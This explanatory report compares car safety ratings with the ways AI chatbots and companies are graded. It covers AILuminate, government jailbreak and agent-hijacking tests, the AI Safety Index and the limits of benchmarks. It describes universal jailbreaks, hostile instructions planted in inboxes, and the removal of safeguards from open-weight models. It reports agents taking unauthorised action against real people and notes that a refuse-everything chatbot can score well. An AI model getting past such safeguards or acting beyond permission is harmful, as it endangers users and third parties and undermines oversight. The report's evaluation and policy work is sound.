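The overall grade can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose a chatbot gave bad answers to 100 of the 1,000 prompts about weapons and to one prompt in each of the other 11 categories. Its total would be 111, which is "very good" in the example above. Anyone who looked up its grade for weapons would still find a "poor", assuming the reference system gave 2 per cent bad answers there as well. IIHS's demerits make a weakness harder to hide in this way, because a poor grade for safety features pulls down the car's overall grade.

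AILuminate also shares IIHS's blindness to false alarms, so a chatbot that refused everything would be graded "excellent".

Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge other limits. A single question and answer cannot show harm that builds up over a long conversation. Neither kind of imagined user is an expert, and an expert who adapted to a particular model would get "a substantially higher unsafe rate". They describe a preliminary study by PRISM Eval, a company that tests AI systems, in which the success rate of attack prompts rose from 8 to 78 per cent in fewer than five rounds of improvement.

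The panel of judges also makes mistakes, often marking harmless answers as bad because MLCommons tuned it to miss as few bad ones as possible. It makes the same kind of mistake on the reference system, which cancels out much of the error, but the remaining uncertainty can still span more than one grade. MLCommons also tested some chatbots through the developer's own interface, where extra filters may be running, while the filters on an open model depend on whoever installs it. A better grade might therefore reflect a better model or only better filters.

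Some of these problems came to light because MLCommons looked for them. According to *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), the team behind the 2024 trial version listed ways the benchmark might give people a false sense of safety, and more than 100 researchers and engineers then worked on the next version. This is good practice for a rater. By contrast, there is no published estimate of how often the overall grade based on IIHS's demerit weights might mislead.

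In mid-2026 the safety benchmark was still at version 1.0. MLCommons publishes overall and hazard grades for the systems it tests in English and French. Its paper *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* (2026) reports that 109 models have been tested across all its AILuminate benchmarks. The main addition is a draft jailbreak benchmark, version 0.5, which measures how much worse a chatbot does under hostile prompts than under ordinary ones. This partly fills the gap left by the missing expert. For now, MLCommons runs it on models with open weights and withholds their names, so the results can't help anyone choose between products.

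### What government testers have found

Government testers use the skilled attackers that AILuminate leaves out. AISI has studied more than 30 advanced systems and found a universal jailbreak for every one whose safeguards it tested. The forbidden information it obtained was about as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would have given. But the time AISI needed to find a jailbreak varied enormously, and the institute argues that delay is valuable because it gives defences elsewhere time to improve before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and easy for anyone to use.

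Protection also varies within a single product. Developers guard most heavily against biological misuse, and AISI often found the safeguards on other subjects much easier to get past. Open-weight models are particularly hard to protect because anyone who downloads one can remove its refusals and disable its filters with little effort, and the developer cannot repair a copy it no longer controls.

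Expert hours are a sensible unit for a grade, but a grade based on them may become outdated. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers automate their work, the seven hours an expert needed to break a defence in 2025 may be a poor guide to how long the same defence would last a year later.

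AISI's trends report doesn't set out to compare named developers, so readers learn that some products are far better protected than others but not which ones. The American government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has named developers. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) compares three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic. Under a common jailbreaking technique, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI also tested whether outsiders could use malicious instructions to hijack agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks such as handling email. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely to follow the instructions as those built on the American models.

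A gap of 94 to 8 is too wide to blame on the choice of test prompts. Still, the White House had specifically ordered evaluations of Chinese models, and the Commerce Secretary announced the results as proof that "American AI dominates". The centre's figures don't show how the American models differ from one another, which is what most American buyers would want to know.

A public competition came closer to a fair ranking. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model, but far more often against some than others. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models tended to work on the weaker ones too, but not the reverse. A rater might therefore try attacks that beat the strongest product on all the others,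 though it would still need to design attacks for each product.

The American results have since stopped appearing. In June 2026, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out a new executive order, according to unnamed sources in the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Later in the year, Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void* reported that the centre was still not publishing and had no permanent head, though the article is a repost and so weaker evidence. AISI did publish one joint assessment in July, but it covered a Chinese model's hacking ability, not its safeguards.

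Under the executive order, the government will classify its process for deciding which models have advanced hacking abilities, according to Hickok's *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026). Hickok accepts that this keeps adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect, but objects that developers will presumably learn their own scores while the public will not. The administration also finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August but did not publish it, CBS News reported in September in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The administration later refused to give key documents about the framework to a non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

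Testing infrastructure is therefore the furthest along of Frazier's three requirements. But his formula also depended on the public seeing the results, and public access to them has declined in the United States.

### An IIHS-style test for a chatbot

The following test is this report's own illustration, and no rater uses it. The product tested is an assistant that answers questions and, if users connect their accounts, reads their email and buys things for them. The rater buys ordinary subscriptions and uses four features of the IIHS protocol: simulated misuse, response deadlines, grading on the worst trial, and checks that protections cannot be switched off.

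Of the IIHS methods, simulated misuse transfers best to AI assistants. Instead of holding a foam block, a tester asks the assistant to help with a fraud, or plants a hostile instruction in a test inbox to see whether the assistant obeys it. IIHS can keep its props for years because drivers look away from the road in a limited number of ways, but AI attackers keep inventing new methods. The rater therefore needs both a fixed set of prompts, which makes grades comparable, and a timed session in which experts try whatever they like. To catch false alarms, it should also include innocent requests that resemble forbidden ones, such as a nurse's question about overdoses, and count the refusals.

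Testing an agent also requires stricter containment than a test track provides. During a routine evaluation of hacking ability in 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found that AI agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. Before letting an assistant spend money, the rater would need a closed imitation of the internet with fictional shops and correspondents.

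Response deadlines apply only partly to AI safeguards. When a user asks one forbidden question, the safeguard either blocks the answer or doesn't, so there is nothing to time. Deadlines make more sense for account monitoring. IIHS expects more from the car at 10, 20 and 35 seconds, and the rater could likewise expect a warning after five plainly criminal requests, a staff review after 20, and suspension after 35. These numbers are placeholders and would need justification. For the agent, the deadline should be an event, so something must stop a hijacked assistant before its first payment or outgoing email, regardless of how many seconds have passed. By contrast, AISI measures how long a safeguard survives an attack, so a longer time is better.

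Grading on the worst trial does not carry over as it stands. IIHS makes three runs, and a car that fails one of them has a serious fault. Suppose the assistant fails on one attempt in 1,000, and each attempt is independent. The chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

That gives about a 0.3 per cent chance of finding the fault in three attempts, 63 per cent in 1,000 and over 99 per cent in 5,000. With enough attempts every product would fail, which is roughly what AISI and the hijacking competition found, and a scorecard that rates every product poor doesn't help anyone choose between them.

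Averaging doesn't solve this, because an attacker who wants one recipe can keep trying until he gets it. CAISI noted about its own hijacking experiments that repeated attempts may give a more realistic result, and that results for particular tasks can be informative alongside the total. The rater could therefore record how many attempts or expert hours it took to produce the first failure in each serious category, and base the overall grade on the weakest category. The chatbot with 100 bad answers about weapons would then get a poor overall grade.

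Testing whether protections can be switched off carries over well to an AI product that the developer runs on its own computers. IIHS's testers try to start the automation with the seat belt unfastened. The AI rater would check every setting and every route to the assistant (website, phone app, and the connection other companies' software uses) to find any where the filters are off or the assistant no longer asks before it pays. If the developer offers a less restricted version to approved professionals, the rater should grade it separately, as IIHS does with different vehicles.

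A model with open weights would fail this check because its users can remove any safeguard the developer added. If the rater copied IIHS's rule that a car with no driver monitoring is rated poor whatever else it does, every open model would be rated poor, including small ones that couldn't do much harm. Leaving dangerous material out of a model's training gives protection that is harder to remove. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that this approach was effective and selective in open models that work with proteins, but not necessarily durable if somebody trained the model further. To grade this protection fairly, a rater would have to do that further training itself and then run the tests again.

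## The case for grading what AI companies disclose and do

A rater who buys a subscription to a chatbot can grade only what subscribers get. The developer's own staff usually start using a new model before the public does, so a model that deceives people could do harm inside the company before its release. A subscriber also can't find out how the company treats an engineer who reports a danger. People who favor grading the company want raters to learn about these things from documents, questionnaires and journalism.

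### What a subscription cannot show

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) applies this view to nine AI companies. The institute is a non-profit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies and campaigns on AI policy. Only OpenAI told it how outside testing fitted in with the company's own use of a model. It said outside testers finished only after its staff had been using the model widely for some time.

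Companies also differ in how closely they watch the models their staff use. OpenAI has described using one of its strongest models to review everything its internal coding agents do, including their written reasoning, and to alert the company to anything that seems to go against the user's intentions. The institute found no public plan of this kind from xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral.

It is just as hard to tell from outside who can halt a release. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that advises on dangerous models. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear which body could stop a release if senior executives wanted to go ahead. Testing ChatGPT and Gemini, even for a year, would not reveal either of these facts.

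A company's legal form can matter too. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its charter commits it to a public purpose as well as to profit. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can appoint a growing share of its board. xAI had a similar legal status but quietly gave it up in May 2024, and still claimed it in court a year later.

Some of the most useful disclosures concern tests that outsiders cannot repeat. Developers often test a version of the model with its refusals removed, which subscribers cannot use, to find out what it could do if the safeguards failed. Meta concluded that, without safeguards, its Muse Spark model met the company's own threshold for high risk in chemistry and biology, and that the safeguards reduced the risk to moderate or lower.

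Grading the company also means comparing its policies with its conduct. Meta's written policy on protecting whistleblowers (employees who report wrongdoing) is fairly good, but the company enforced an agreement that forbids a former director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, to disparage it. An emergency arbitration ruling now bars her from promoting her memoir, and she faces a $50,000 fine for each breach. The institute's reviewers lowered Meta's grade for this. They also criticised all four leading companies for weakening earlier pledges to pause development, which no product test would have detected.

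Supporters also expect grades to make companies more open. The Future of Life Institute wants its comparisons to put reputational pressure on companies, and it sends them a survey in which they can disclose more than they have published. Google has not published its whistleblowing policy, but its survey answers helped the policy score 5.6 out of 10 for quality, almost the same as Anthropic's 5.7.

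Disclosure helps much less with grading security. If thieves copied a model's weights, they could run it without the developer's filters or monitoring. Companies rarely publish what they spend on preventing this, so the institute can't assess it. Instead, it looks at how companies assess the hacking risks of their own models, which doesn't measure how well they protect the weights. A grade for security would probably need an auditor with access to the company's facilities.

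### How the institute arrives at a grade

The institute publishes the Index twice a year, and the Summer 2026 edition is the fourth. To choose companies, its staff started with a public leaderboard of model ability from 11 April 2026. They also considered whether companies were still investing in advanced models, and wanted at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. They chose Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai, and the French company Mistral.

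The staff then gathered evidence on 37 indicators, which they sort into six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | What reviewers consider | Best grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | How the company tests for dangerous abilities, and whether outsiders check | C+ |
| Current harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, privacy, incidents, military use | B- |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Published plans for managing severe risks | B- |
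| Existential safety | 4 | Plans and research for keeping control of much more capable AI | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure and whistleblowing | B |
| Information sharing | 10 | Openness about products, risks and policy positions | B+ |

Most of the evidence is public: companies' reports on their models, research papers, policy documents, benchmark results and news stories. On 20 April the institute also emailed each company a survey of 35 questions. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. This edition's survey includes questions about companies' ties to their outside testers, such as whether the testers depend on the companies for money.

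The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so incidents later that summer could not affect the grades. That day it sent the evidence to seven volunteer reviewers, who are AI researchers and governance experts. Each reviewer graded only the domains closest to their expertise and gave every company a letter based on a written scale. For safety frameworks, a C means the company names its risks and some measures against them but lacks clear thresholds or detail about who is in charge. An F means it has no credible framework.

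Reviewers decide for themselves how much each indicator counts within a domain. One reviewer could treat a missing safety framework as decisive, while another gives more weight to a strong safety team. The institute then averages the reviewers' grades into a domain score and the six domain scores into an overall score.

Leaving the weights open makes sense when nobody knows the right ones, since fixed numbers such as IIHS's demerits can look more scientific than they are. But it also means outsiders cannot recalculate the Index as they can a car's grade. The institute that publishes the Index keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the seven reviewers broadly agreed or one severe grader lowered a company's grade.

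Averaging also gives indicators weights that nobody chose on the basis of importance. Each domain counts for a sixth of the overall score, whether it has four indicators or ten. Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing. If reviewers weighted the four equally, whistleblowing would make up an eighth of a company's overall score, more than all the safety benchmarks together.

### The small part that comes from tests

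Four of the 37 indicators are safety benchmark results, all in the current harms domain. The institute copied these results from public leaderboards in May 2026 and did not run the tests itself. The other indicators rest mainly on what companies publish or say in the survey, along with reports from journalists and outside researchers.

One of the four, HELM Safety, comes from Stanford University and combines five tests, including one of resistance to jailbreaks. Another Stanford benchmark, AIR-Bench, uses 5,694 prompts covering 314 kinds of risk and measures how often a model refuses. TrustLLM covers truthfulness, privacy and fairness as well as safety. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, combines six tests that measure, among other things, whether a model lies under pressure and whether attackers can hijack an agent.

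The test results and the grades often diverge. Alibaba Cloud's model had the best HELM Safety score, 0.98 out of 1, but the company's grade was C- for current harms and D- overall. Google DeepMind and xAI both scored 0.87, yet reviewers gave Google a C for current harms and gave xAI an F in response to reports that its chatbot, Grok, had produced sexualised images of real people. Researchers estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in under two weeks, some 23,000 of them depicting children.

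A product test of Grok's image generator would also have found the problem, but only if the tester had thought to look for it. The Index included it because journalists and researchers had already documented the harm, and such a record is useful evidence whether or not anyone designed a test for that harm. These records depend on reporters taking an interest, though, and reporters pay more attention to Grok than to Mistral's chatbot.

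With equal weights, the four benchmarks would make up four-ninths of one domain, or about 7 per cent of the overall score. A company that improved its benchmark results from the equivalent of an F to an A would gain about 0.3 points overall, roughly the difference between a C and a C+. The Index is therefore a poorer guide than AILuminate for a buyer who only wants to know which chatbot will refuse to help a fraudster.

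Results taken from other sources also need checking. Google's 0.87 on HELM Safety is the average of only four of the benchmark's five tests. The institute's table lists a score of zero on the fifth, a test of social bias, and including it would lower the average to 0.70. The zero may mean the result was missing, but the table includes no explanation. Meta had no results on any of the four benchmarks, so its D- for current harms is based entirely on other evidence.

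### How much a small difference can change a grade

The institute turns letters into numbers on the scale that American universities use. A B is worth 3.0, a B- 2.7, a C+ 2.3, a C 2.0, a C- 1.7, a D+ 1.3, a D 1.0, a D- 0.7 and an F zero. Anthropic received C+, B-, B-, D+, B and B+ in the six domains, so its average should be

(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) ÷ 6 = 2.55

The published score is 2.66. It is higher than the average of the letter grades because the institute calculates it from the domain scores before converting them to letters. A domain score of 2.6, for example, appears on the scorecard as a C+, which converts back to only 2.3. All nine companies have a published score above the average of their letters, as expected if the institute always rounds down.

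The table shows both figures, and how far each published score is from the nearest point at which the grade would change.

| Company | Published score | Grade | Average from letters | Nearest change of grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | 2.55 | 0.04 below a B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | 2.10 | 0.02 below a C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | 1.95 | 0.01 above the minimum for a C |
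| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | 1.05 | 0.02 above the minimum for a D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | 0.57 | 0.12 below a D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | 0.68 | 0.13 below a D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | 0.45 | 0.05 below a D- |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | 0.23 | 0.23 below a D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | 0.12 | 0.37 below a D- |

Five of the nine companies are within 0.05 of a different grade. If five reviewers graded each domain and one of them raised OpenAI's grade in one domain from a C to a C+, its domain score would go up by 0.06 and its overall score by 0.01. Two or three such changes would give OpenAI a C+. The Future of Life Institute's report lists OpenAI's score of 2.28 as a C in the scorecard and a C+ in the text.

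The scorecard also has arrows for companies whose grades have changed since the Winter 2025 edition. OpenAI's points down because it went from C+ to C, and Meta's points up because it went from D to D+. OpenAI missed its old grade by 0.02, and Meta reached its new one by the same margin. The arrow doesn't show how far OpenAI's score fell, which may be as little as 0.02 or as much as 0.4. Part of the change may also reflect changes in the rating process, since the institute added a reviewer and two indicators, on incidents and military use, between the editions.

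The grades also depend on the scale. On its web page, the Future of Life Institute describes a simpler scale with only whole letters. If the institute rounded its grades down to fit that scale, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would all get a C, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud would join the three companies that already fail.

The order of the leading companies is much more reliable than their letter grades. Anthropic is 0.38 points ahead of OpenAI, which is 0.27 ahead of Google DeepMind, and Meta is a further 0.69 behind. Many reviewers would have to change their minds to reverse the order of any two of these companies. But Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are only 0.01 apart and would swap places if the institute averaged the letters instead of the underlying scores. The institute could help readers by publishing the six domain scores as numbers, along with the range of the reviewers' grades.

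### Two narrower scorecards

Other raters avoid some of these difficulties by grading fewer things. SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in risk management, grades only companies' safety frameworks. In these documents, developers list the dangerous abilities they watch for and say what they will do if a model acquires them. SaferAI grades how thoroughly a company looks for risks, whether it sets measurable thresholds, how it plans to reduce the risks, and who is responsible.

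In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), SaferAI's researchers divided these four topics into 65 criteria and used them to score the frameworks of twelve companies. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. They calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score only 52 per cent. SaferAI has since updated its ratings, most recently in July 2026.

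The same exercise with the cars that IIHS graded in 2024 gives an overall rating of good, so carmakers could have learned nearly everything they needed from one another. AI developers could not have, at least in 2025, because nearly half of what SaferAI asks for was missing from all twelve frameworks. Either the whole industry was far behind, or SaferAI's standard, which comes from older safety-critical industries, includes things that AI developers don't yet know how to do. Estimating the probability of a catastrophe may be one of them.

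A company can learn more exactly what to change from SaferAI's detailed criteria than from a panel's C-. But SaferAI rates frameworks, which are only promises, while the Index covers more and may show when a company has broken its promises. The two ratings are also less independent than they look, because SaferAI gave the institute its indicators and underlying evidence on frameworks. The institute's reviewers did their own scoring, but if they and SaferAI both find that thresholds are vague, the second finding adds little evidence.

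The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which began at Stanford, grades openness alone. Its 100 indicators cover topics such as training data, computing power and how people use the model, and a company gets a point for each one on which it discloses enough. The average score was 40 in the 2025 edition, down from 58 the year before, though new indicators and newly included companies may explain part of the drop. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-making company Midjourney scored 14 each.

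Since this index measures only disclosure, a company that published an honest account of poor safeguards would earn its points, and one with excellent but secret safeguards would not. IBM's score of 95 therefore does not show that its models are safe. The Future of Life Institute tries to grade safety itself with much of the same kind of evidence, which makes silence a problem, because a company that discloses nothing may have good safeguards or poor ones.

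### Telling silence from bad practice

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that companies control most of what outsiders know about them, which makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor strategy and implementation. It also can't verify individual companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful, which it calls "a significant limitation given the high stakes involved".

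The effect is easiest to see in its grades for whistleblowing policies. The institute's staff score each policy from 0 to 10 on 29 points, such as whether employees can report anonymously and whether they can appeal, and give 0 wherever they have no information. Suppose one company discloses its practice on 10 of the 29 points and scores 8 on each, while another discloses everything and scores 3 on each. On a simple average, the first company gets 80 ÷ 29, or about 2.8, and the second gets 3.0. The second company comes out ahead even though its practices are worse on all 10 points where the two can be compared.

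Actual scores contain the same ambiguity. Z.ai answered the survey but skipped the questions on whistleblowing, and scored zero. Mistral says it has a formal whistleblowing policy but hasn't published it, and scored 0.5. Either company might treat whistleblowers well or badly. The institute's reviewers disagreed about how to read such gaps. Some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, and others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation there. All three companies received an F for governance and accountability.

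An F also goes further than the evidence supports. On the institute's scale for risk assessment, an F means that a company has no credible assessment and that serious harm is uncontrolled. If a company has published nothing, a reviewer can be fairly sure that it has no credible *public* assessment, but can only guess whether serious harm is uncontrolled.

Chinese companies are also harder to grade on disclosure because they may tell their regulator things that American companies tell the public. China requires them to file information about their algorithms and assess the security of some products before release. The institute therefore gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese rules, and it suggests the rules may partly explain why Chinese companies make so few voluntary commitments. But information filed privately with a regulator doesn't help foreign buyers, and the institute notes that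 China has no binding national rules on the most extreme risks.

Raters still have a good reason to score silence as zero. If they skipped missing answers and averaged the rest, companies would have an incentive to publish only their strengths. A zero removes that incentive and gives companies with good practices a reason to describe them. The argument is weaker when companies have other reasons for silence, such as legal caution or fear of helping attackers. Scoring silence as zero also does not discourage false answers, which would score better than honest admissions of weakness.

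A rater could keep the incentive and remove most of the ambiguity by publishing one figure for how much a company disclosed and another for the quality of its answers. In the whistleblowing example, the first company would be listed with 10 of 29 questions answered and an average score of 8, and the second with all 29 answered and an average of 3. Readers could then see that the first company was secretive and the second was open about its weak protection.

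AI companies' claims about their safeguards are harder to verify than carmakers' claims. IIHS also relies on carmakers' own statements for some things, but thousands of people own the cars, so someone would probably discover a false claim. Euro NCAP's laboratories check carmakers' claims at random. Nobody randomly checks what AI companies tell the Future of Life Institute about who reads the logs of their internal agents, and no customer could discover a false answer by chance.

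Legal duties to disclose may close part of this gap. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new model. A company covered by the law that published nothing would be violating it, so a rater could fairly mark it down. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring independent audits. An auditor could check whether a developer's internal monitoring exists, and a rater allowed to see the findings could rely less on the company's own statements when grading what it does.

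## The case that cars are a poor model for AI

In 2023 the American senator Richard Blumenthal said that AI needed safety measures like those already in place for planes, cars, drugs and medical devices, because "AI safety is no different". Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), computer scientists and legal scholars at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, quote this in *Beyond Benchmarks* as an example of a misleading metaphor. They think that regulators who copy car testing will promise safety that no test of today's AI can establish.

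Other sceptics have narrower complaints. They point out that AI harms are hard to count, that people attack AI safeguards on purpose, that one system does thousands of different jobs, and that a model needs stronger safeguards as its abilities grow. Parts of this case count against any rating of AI, while other parts count only against a rating modelled too closely on car ratings.

### Harm that is hard to count

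Crash testers know what to measure because researchers have worked out how much force a human chest or neck can bear, and accident records show which kinds of crash kill people. A tester can therefore reproduce a deadly crash and read from the dummy's sensors whether a person would have lived. Frazier conceded that AI harms are less visible. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) add that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. They also found little evidence on how to measure how severe or common the newer risks are.

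Even an accurate count of harms may not show what caused them. OpenAI's data suggest that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 490,000 people, show signs of an acute mental health crisis such as psychosis or mania. The chatbot may have made some of them worse, while others may already have been ill and used it more often for that reason. Bengio and colleagues found no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular condition. Crash investigators do not have this problem, because the injuries they record did not cause the crash.

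Rare disasters are harder still. Suppose that weak safeguards would lead to one catastrophe every ten years on average, and strong ones to one every twenty. The chance of getting through five years without a catastrophe is

- weak safeguards: e^(−5/10), or about 61 per cent
- strong safeguards: e^(−5/20), or about 78 per cent

A rater could learn very little about which kind of safeguards the industry had from five years without a disaster. Other industries mostly learned from disasters. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recounts that American drug makers did not need approval before selling a medicine until after a medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937. The paper expresses the hope that AI auditing will bring similar progress without a catastrophe to prompt it.

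People could start counting the more common harms. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, recommend a reporting system like those for medicines, in which developers must report a short list of severe events and anyone may report less severe ones. They keep the mandatory list short because a broad duty could swamp the system with poor reports. Such systems can find harms that trials miss. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems*, describe how reports to an American database helped reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination. Officials then added a warning and adjusted the recommended dosage for boys aged 12 to 17, the group most affected.

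According to *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), the United States still has no standard, mandatory channel for reporting AI failures, although California's SB 53 has incident-reporting rules. A rater who used such reports would also need to know how many people use each product, or the most popular chatbot would look the most dangerous.

The comparison with crash tests is also a little unfair, because IIHS based its grades for driver-assistance safeguards on the link between looking away and crashing, not on crash counts. A rater of AI could do the same for fraud or sexualised images if researchers measured a similar link. No rater can show that a good grade prevents a catastrophe that has never happened. For such a catastrophe, a rater can report at most how hard the product is to misuse.

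### Users who search for weaknesses

Unlike the barrier in a crash test, attackers study the AI system they are trying to break. Bengio and colleagues describe this as a game of "cat and mouse". Developers need examples of a failure before they can train a model to avoid it, and attackers keep finding new failures. One project collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models from members of the public. The success rate of attacks has been falling but was still fairly high when the review appeared in February 2026. An attacker can also publish a successful attack, and people with no skill of their own can then use it against the same product anywhere.

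This argument applies to crash tests more than to ratings of driver-assistance systems. Drivers also defeat safeguards on purpose, which is why IIHS straps a weight to the steering wheel, and they can share their tricks. The difference is mainly in speed and reach. A driver who defeats his car's safeguards endangers himself and the people near him, and the weight will still be a fair test of a wheel sensor in five years. A particular attack on a chatbot may stop working within weeks, because a developer that runs the product on its own computers can fix the weakness for every user at once.

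Any IIHS tester who uses the same weight should get much the same result, but Bengio and colleagues report that researchers doubt whether red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers, gives reproducible results. The choice of testers, their instructions, the number of rounds and the model's access to tools all affect what the testers find. A team may also find nothing because it lacked time or access.

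If one rater's team breaks a chatbot in seven hours and another rater's team breaks a rival in ten, the figures don't show which chatbot is better protected. A rater can still produce a fair ranking by giving the same team the same time and tools for every product. The ranking should carry a date and expire after months. Euro NCAP's six-year limit would mislead people if applied to AI, because deliberate attacks keep a fixed test from staying valid that long, but raters can repeat their tests.

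### Too many tasks for a short list

IIHS can cover a driver-assistance safeguard in seven categories because the driver has a single task, whereas a chatbot may be asked to draft a will or comfort a widow. Weidinger and colleagues point out that designers deliberately leave these systems open-ended, that the same question can produce different answers, and that a user's relationship with a chatbot may change unexpectedly over time. They conclude that benchmarks, leaderboards and audits together cannot give assurances about subjects or groups of users beyond those tested.

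*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a study of policing, argues that people can calculate how often a narrow system succeeds because its task is fixed. A camera that reads number plates, for example, gets each plate either right or wrong. But two detectives may disagree about whether a general-purpose system has summarised a witness statement correctly, and no settled standard exists to decide between them.

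Stanovsky and colleagues have a deeper objection, which would hold even if a rater could test a million tasks. They think that car tests work because physics connects the crash in the laboratory to crashes on the road. By Newton's second law,

F = m × a

where F is force, m is mass and a is acceleration. A car that protects its passengers when it hits a barrier at 50 km/h should also protect them at 30 km/h, because it decelerates less sharply and the force is smaller. A deep learning model, the kind behind every modern chatbot, learns billions of numerical weights from data. Nobody has a theory that predicts its answer to one request from its answer to another.

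Stanovsky and colleagues give the example of a talking toy for children. A regulator tests the toy with six requests, three dangerous and three safe. By accident, all the dangerous ones contain the word "help" and none of the safe ones do. A toy that had learned only to refuse sentences containing "help" would get full marks. But it would explain bomb-making to a child who asked it to "provide instructions" instead of "help". They conclude that nobody can currently know whether a benchmark of any size indicates how a model will behave in future.

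This conclusion goes too far for ordinary use. A pollster needs no theory of why people vote as they do if she picks voters at random. A rater could likewise estimate how often a chatbot answers hazardous requests badly by drawing them at random from those that users make. If the rater tried 12,000 such requests and saw no bad answers, a standard rule of thumb gives 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ 12,000, or one in 4,000.

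A safeguard that fails on one in 4,000 hazardous requests still doesn't guarantee safety. At least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, according to Bengio and colleagues. If one in a thousand of them made one hazardous request a week, that failure rate would produce 175 harmful answers weekly.

A random draw of prompts is also hard to achieve, because raters seldom have access to records of what users ask. Hired suppliers write AILuminate's prompts, for example. Stanovsky and colleagues add that developers who keep adjusting a model until it passes will fit it to the quirks of the test, even a hidden one. A fresh sample for each round would reduce this problem a lot, but it would not cover uses that people invent later.

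A benchmark can miss a large drop in reliability. In an experiment described by Bengio and colleagues, researchers trained language models to sound warmer, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a conspiracy theory or giving unsafe medical advice. Yet they scored about as well on benchmarks as the more reliable versions.

Driver-assistance grades also have less basis in physics than crash tests do. No equation predicts what a bored commuter will do after an hour on the motorway from a test with a driver holding a foam block. Cars also now fail in ways that engineers did not expect. Some brake hard for no obvious reason, a problem known as phantom braking. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* reports that it affects self-driving cars from many makers as well as cars with driver assistance. Experts at first blamed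 people who followed too closely, but the number of reported crashes grew, and the cause was still unknown when the article appeared.

Stanovsky and colleagues accept that cars and drugs also involve uncertainty, but argue that engineers can revise a causal theory after a failure, whereas deep learning has no such theory to revise. Phantom braking makes this contrast less sharp than it was when cars were mostly mechanical.

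European regulators require more than a short list of tests for cars that drive themselves. According to *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), a maker that wants approval for an automated vehicle must test it, document it in detail, run a safety management system and validate any simulations it uses. A rater of general-purpose AI would need a similar mix of methods. The AI's tasks are too varied for a short list of tests to represent everything it does, but a rater could still grade one kind of use.

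Where a malfunction would be grave, as in medical devices or border control, Stanovsky and colleagues instead want a human to oversee and answer for every suggestion the AI makes, however well it scores on tests. For games and spam filters, they would accept a warning label. But a human who approves the suggestions of a system that is usually right is in much the same position as a driver using partial automation, so their proposal leads back to the comparison with cars.

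Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Stanovsky and colleagues recognize that the human may become a "rubber stamp" and call for research on ways to keep that person engaged. Someone would then have to test whether those methods work, and the IIHS tests of inattentive drivers would be a good starting point.

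### A pass mark that becomes too low

An AI assistant needs little protection on chemistry if it has only school-textbook knowledge of the subject, but a great deal if it could coach a novice through making a nerve agent. If a rater required safeguards to withstand seven hours of expert attack, that standard might be needlessly strict for the first assistant and dangerously lax for the second.

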